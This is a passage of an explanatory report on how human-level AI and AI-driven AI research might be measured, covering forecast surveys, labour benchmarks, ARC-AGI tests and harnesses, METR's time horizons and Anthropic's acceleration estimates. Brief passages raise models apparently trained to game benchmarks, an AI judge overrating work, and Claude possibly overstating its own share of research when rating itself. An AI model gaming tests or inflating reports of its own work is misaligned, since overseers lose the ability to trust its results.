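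Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. The second group's answers tend to imply later dates.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for when machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This much-discussed change was less than a fifth as large as the gap between the two questions in 2023. In the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026, the date for every task was 2042. Comparing answers to the same question over time is reasonable, and these answers suggest that researchers now expect capable machines sooner. The dates depend most on which question was asked, so a date quoted without its question is incomplete.

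### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers can give machines real jobs and check the results rather than rely on forecasts. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 areas of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and are worth about $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

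Each AI receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three trained reviewers compare the result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| System | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
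| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, but not all of that came from better models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts before submission. Their budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests. The results are still a fair measure of what each system could do with the resources it had.

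The sample is also fairly small. If the projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 is about 11% to 20%. Differences of one or two projects between the weaker systems are very weak evidence that one is better than another.

Human reviewers are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older systems. The judge ranked the systems in roughly the right order, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human reviewers gave it, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%. One project shows how such a judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this, and current AI systems are still poor at operating 3D software.

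Projects that took people longer were not harder for the machines. The machines failed at some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Employers therefore can't assume that machines will take over short jobs first.

A perfect score wouldn't mean that machines could replace freelancers. The index leaves out physical work, projects that need direct contact with a client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside two similar benchmarks and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that whole professions can be automated. Much of a freelancer's skill lies in finding out what an unsure client wants, which the index doesn't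 test because it supplies the brief.

Scores also depend heavily on which tasks the designers choose. The leading system passes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which come from professional work and have verifiable outcomes. That system is newer than Fable 5, but this may not explain the whole difference in scores, because a task with a verifiable answer may be easier for a machine than an advertisement that has to please a client.

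### Why employment lags behind ability

A machine that can do a job may still cost too much. Fable 5 produced acceptable work in about 16% of its attempts. If each attempt used the whole $150 budget, a client would spend about $950 for every acceptable result, compared with an average project price of about $630. Many attempts probably cost less, but the client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results. At a 50% success rate, the same budget would come to $300 per acceptable result.

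Regulation can delay the use of machines even after their cost falls. If the law requires a licensed human to sign an audit or counsel a couple, a machine can't take over the job even if it does the work better. Companies also need time to reorganise their work, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade customers to accept the change. These delays differ between countries, so the same machine could appear human-level in one labour market and not in another.

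Economic statistics show limited change so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 aggregate signs that AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no evidence of this in May 2026. The lab also found that employment trends across occupations were related to how much people used AI to automate work, but not to how much they used it to assist their own work. Demand may shift instead of disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours.

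People might keep working even after machines surpass them at everything. The Foresight Institute makes this point using the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 12 reports or pack 60 boxes, while a person can write one report or pack 20 boxes. The machine is better at both, but using it to pack 20 boxes means giving up four reports, while a person who packs them gives up only one. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense for them to write and for people to pack. The law doesn't guarantee that packing will pay a living wage, and the argument weakens if machines are cheap to copy.

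Employment figures can also overstate what machines can do. A recession or a move of work abroad can destroy jobs that no machine can do, and one narrow invention can eliminate an occupation. Nilsson avoided most of these problems by requiring only the capability to automate jobs, whether or not anyone had automated them. He did so partly because some jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had. A government that wants advance warning should likewise measure how well machines perform sample jobs, rather than wait for employment to change.

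## Tests based on a range of abilities

Most jobs require several abilities, so a machine that fails at a job may lack only one of them. Some researchers therefore try to measure the abilities themselves. They have to decide which abilities to count, how to combine the scores, and what score a human would get.

### Universal intelligence

The broadest proposal covers every goal a machine could pursue. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on experts' definitions of human intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a chess program. An environment is whatever it acts on, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that records how well the agent is doing. Their formula is:

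Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is one environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
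- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

An agent scores well if it can spot and exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, scores badly because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. That is the right result for a measure of generality, though few people would find the crude program useful.

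Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of those programs will run for ever. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing the agent in many randomly generated environments. The estimate would still depend on the programming language used to measure the programs' lengths. If a change of language added ten bits to one environment's description and none to another's, their relative weights would change by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly capable agents, but they admit the problem has no elegant solution yet.

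Even a good estimate of a machine's score wouldn't show whether it had surpassed people, because the formula has no human threshold and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. If they are right, a program could outscore people without being able to follow a conversation.

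*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) proposes a general measure that compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce, on a logarithmic scale, with the length of the system's description. Block's lookup table scores almost zero because its description is so long. But a brain's score depends on whether the description is of its synapses or its molecules, so this measure doesn't give machines a single human score to beat either.

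### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI, which compares machines with people directly. It rates a system on performance and generality separately. For performance, the comparison is mostly with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
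| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system is rated as narrow if it handles a limited set of tasks, and as general if it handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as an emerging AGI. Because they rate performance and generality separately, a brilliant chess program does not count as general. The framework also distinguishes matching people from surpassing them, which many definitions of AGI do not.

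Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to test and how many a system must do well, so their scheme can't by itself settle a dispute about a system's level. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 20th on the other 40. It would count as a virtuoso AGI if the requirement is 60% of tasks, but only as an emerging AGI if the requirement is 90%.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

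*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the theory's broad abilities roughly correspond to subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning and perception.

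Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and weighted each at 10%, so a system with all of them scores 100%. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
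| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked in these tests. Most of the rest came from reasoning and mathematics. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Developers work around this by letting a model reread a long record of earlier events. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

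A total can hide a gap like this. Consider two imaginary systems:

- System A has full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage: 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%.
- System B has nine-tenths of the marks on every ability: 10 × 9% = 90%.

System B could learn a new job over several months, though it would be slightly weak in every ability. System A would do superb work for an afternoon but would need to be told everything again the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues use system A's case as a warning, and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They also concede that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70%, system A would score 70% and system B would still score 90%.

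Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would expose the gap, since a single zero makes the product zero. But it would also give zero to a deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing. A forecaster would do better to set a minimum score for each ability that the forecast depends on. For a forecast about office work, that might mean requiring a high score for memory storage and ignoring musical rhythm.

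The 100% mark is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents mastery of everything on the list, not just a college degree, and many graduates would lose marks on calculus alone. A system could therefore be more capable than most graduates and still score below 100%.

Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. A person who can repeat a long string of digits tends to do well on other mental tests, which is partly why psychologists use this task. But a computer can store a billion digits without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter made this point about the IQ test questions on memory and arithmetic, abilities that people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many abilities and by treating a good score on any one set of questions as necessary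 but usually not sufficient. They also recommend rewording questions in case a developer has trained a system on them. But their graders have to use judgement, so two graders could give the same system different totals.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures for machine abilities from the 2025 table of scores, although newer models may well do better. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI able to create a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI as they define it, so governments should not wait for a score of 100% before they worry.

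### Easy for humans, hard for machines

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, runs a series of tests based on this idea. It defines AGI as a system that can learn whatever people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation aims to build tests that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

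Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI scores stayed below 20% until 2024. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first test and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

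ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games shown on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, in which the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

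The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level the player completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that finished every level of every game would still score only 4% if it took five times as many actions as the baseline. A cap stops one very fast level from distorting the total, and later levels count for more.

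ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that "Humans score 100%", meaning that people can solve every game, not that a typical person would. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers could keep it if at least two finished, so as many as eight might have failed. The designers set the human baseline for the number of actions at roughly the median among people who completed a level, leaving out everyone who gave up. At launch they used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

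OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* claims that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human score, but its estimate fits the rules for selecting games much better than Alberto's claim does.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. Scores in ARC Prize's standard set-up then rose very quickly:

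| Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It shows the model each new screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and determines what the model can remember from earlier turns.

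The standard harness treats every company's model alike. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses its private reasoning after each action. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, the model had to work out the game again at every turn, and the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI then kept the private reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games, which are easier, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

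ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets a model use such features if its developer provides them. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best result on the standard harness. The runs were faster and mostly cheaper. So most of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what Astra could remember rather than how much it reasoned about each move.

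A harness can also contain help from its designers. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet distinguishes such custom-made harnesses from general settings that any customer can use, which he accepts as fair. The Provider Adapter is one of these general settings.

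For comparing models, 62.7% is the right figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The 99.9% figure seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

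At its maximum reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed people on this measure. But Astra was much more expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the scoring rule does not penalise computation inside the machine. Whether Astra learnt the games "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured by actions or by cost.

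ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world. ARC Prize's definition of AGI also refers to any skill a human can acquire, and 55 games are a small sample of those skills.

### Moved goalposts or poor tests

Machines have passed one test after another without general agreement that they have matched human intelligence. People stopped treating arithmetic and chess as signs of human intelligence once computers were good at them, and success in short Turing tests hasn't settled the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". One explanation is that sceptics change their standards whenever a machine meets them. Another is that the tests measured something that goes with intelligence in people but not in machines.

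ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, which seems at first to support the charge of moving goalposts. The technical report says that the gap between AI and human-level AGI is "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize also looks for tasks that machines still fail, which guarantees a low score at each launch. Suppose machines match people on 50 of 100 kinds of puzzle, and a few years later on 95. A designer who draws each new test from the kinds they still fail will report a score near zero both times, although the number of those kinds has fallen from 50 to 5. The low score shows that machines do badly on those puzzles, but not how far they are from people overall.

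The charge of moving the goalposts isn't quite fair to ARC Prize, though. Moving the goalposts means rejecting a test after agreeing that a pass would count, and ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its approach would also come to a natural end once nobody could find more tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines.

There is better evidence that the tests were poor proxies. A person needs foresight and concentration to play chess well, but Deep Blue relied largely on searching huge numbers of moves. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 were meant to prevent shortcuts, but their designers now believe models learnt to get round the tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until few puzzles of that type are really new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an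 example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it referred to the correct ARC colour for each number.

Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first of Anthropic's models developed after the format became public, and it scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. Its lead was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that The Decoder describes, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, and one private benchmark is weak evidence.

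Poor tests can also make machines look worse than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because of how the harness handled its memory. Researchers disagree about what else held models back. The technical report says perceiving the grids was not the limiting factor, because a model with the right strategy could solve some games in the same format. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. If the second view is right, some early failures made the models' reasoning look worse than it was.

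The two explanations imply different results after a machine passes a test. If the test was a poor proxy, the machine should do much worse on similar tasks that its developers didn't prepare for. If sceptics are moving the goalposts, it should do well on those tasks too, and the sceptics should still object. By this standard, chess was clearly a poor proxy. The earlier ARC tests are a mixed case, because the models that began to solve them brought a real advance in reasoning and later became useful at programming. Dismissing those results entirely is closer to moving the goalposts.

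Researchers can replace a test of intelligence without changing the idea behind it. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence precisely but can only check it for a limited number of patterns, and someone could construct a regular sequence that passes every check. The sensible response is to add better checks and keep the definition. Only people who already had a definition can use this defence. A sceptic who rejects each test after a machine passes it, and never says what would be enough, is making a claim that no evidence could refute.

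ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and an AI's ability to improve itself.

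## AI that does AI research

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines would design better ones still, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Like other markers, AI that can do AI research would show how capable machines have become, but it would also be a sign that they may soon improve much faster, which would leave governments less time to respond.

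### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers lays out Good's reasoning so that critics can say which step they reject. In outline:

1. People build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. This machine is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design, itself included.
3. Each new machine can in turn design a significantly more intelligent one.
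4. If every machine uses this ability, machines eventually become far more intelligent than people.

The third step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th is almost 11 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

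Chalmers considers diminishing returns a serious obstacle but thinks the thesis is plausible. He argues that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer, while an average person could design nothing important. This is weak evidence because it relies on one famous success and ignores equally able people who designed nothing important.

Machines might also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. At this rate, infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Physics rules out infinite speed, and the time factories need to make chips would slow the designers down long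 before they reached any physical limit.

Chalmers shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion applies to any ability that helps to create more of itself, not only general intelligence, and he suggests programming as a candidate. But an explosion in programming skill might not bring much improvement in science or diplomacy. An explosion could also, in principle, begin with a machine that is still worse than people at most things.

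Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion is most likely to fail because people or machines decide not to build the next system. Restricting one system may not be enough to prevent one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in the week after the company tightened security around its Astra model on 7 August, but that other models took up about 85% of what this freed.

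### Four thresholds

Good's machine is too remote to serve as a warning, so AI companies and forecasters have proposed earlier thresholds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses as its threshold an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. People might still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would advance AI under human supervision. The intern would be a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

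The definition of the intern doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours spent on a failed experiment add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to a discovery.

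Anthropic's threshold is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the rate of AI progress. A company could automate all its programming without reaching this threshold if a lack of chips still delayed its experiments. It could also reach the threshold with AI assistants that never completed a project alone. Passing it would therefore show that AI had become extremely useful to human researchers, but not that it had matched them.

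### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tracks progress towards such thresholds by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method. METR times human experts on tasks that range from a few seconds to about eight hours, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should have a 50% chance of completing. The model may take much more or less time than the human experts.

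The curve has this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points give a b of about 0.6, a shallow curve. A model that scored only five percentage points higher on tasks near the 50% horizon would have a 50% horizon of almost seven hours.

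Measuring such small differences takes many tasks, and METR has few long ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that the January 2026 version has 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, up from 14. If a model completes most of them, the results give little indication of where it would start to fail, so its horizon has to be extrapolated. METR therefore regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

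The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, and research often lacks such criteria. A model with a long horizon may therefore be good at programming an experiment but poor at choosing one. OpenAI reports that high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its researchers' coding agents produced in 2026, and that people set the priorities and chose which ideas and results to pursue.

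### A share of the work

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and separate copies of Claude rated AI's involvement in it on a scale from none to full autonomy.

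In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of that work from high-level instructions while people supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just below the level at which Claude counts as leading, a modest improvement could move them all above that level at once. Claude was also the rater, and if it overestimates its own contribution, it will do so in every category. Human researchers could check this by rating a random sample.

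Even an accurate share of the work wouldn't reveal how much faster research was going. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

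The law also helps explain why employees' estimates of their own productivity gains are so much higher than estimates for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the company would go 1.85 times as fast.

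The staff may also be wrong. In a METR trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Their tools, from early 2025, were much weaker than today's, so the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current AI.

### Has progress doubled?

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's test results and risks, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. About seven weeks later, METR gave a higher estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had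 between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results of several ways of analysing it:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
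|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate includes unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 and left out the newest of these models. The lower figure for all developers may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

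Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow before the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure of this number.

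That guess affects whether Anthropic's threshold has been met. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. At that share, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast for AI alone to have doubled it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

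Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes its investigation as her colleagues' work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a comment in which she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appeared to have been crossed already. The post's title refers to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs its own successors without human help. The AI use METR found was short of RSI, because people still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

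### Hidden evidence and late confirmation

Almost all the evidence about these thresholds comes from the companies they apply to. A company has a reason to estimate low, because admitting it has crossed a danger threshold may force it to adopt costly safeguards, but it may also want to estimate high to impress investors. Anthropic has both motives. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in November that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

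METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, apart from free use of their models, so its involvement is an improvement. But before the assessment came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too. His concern is reasonable, and it means the most useful evidence for this marker may also be the most dangerous to publish. Governments could appoint inspectors with security clearances to examine it privately, as they do with military secrets.

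An earlier dispute shows how much public reports can leave out. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

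In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed.

Some delay is unavoidable because researchers can only measure a rate of progress over time. They have to wait for enough new models to distinguish a lasting change from one unusually good release, and the requirement that a doubling be "sustained" lengthens the wait. If they need six months of data, a company that has doubled its pace will have made what used to be a year's progress before anyone can confirm the doubling.

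Tracking the share of research that AI does, or the help it needs, could give earlier warning than a marker of full automation. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A government that relied on a marker of full automation would overlook the same possibility.

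## The 2026 claim that human-level AI has arrived

None of the markers so far has settled whether machines have matched human intelligence. In February 2026, four academics from the University of California San Diego argued that no single test could settle the question, but that the evidence as a whole already shows that machines have reached this level. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* rather than a peer-reviewed paper, they claimed that current large language models are AGI. The four are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones) and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

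### How the argument works

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They set no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. They prefer to reason from clear cases, as the quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* show. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

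Erika Johnson's summary for the university lists four things that they think general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection: few people know everything even about their own speciality.
- Universality: nobody can do every cognitive task.
- Human likeness: the human brain is only one kind of cognitive system.
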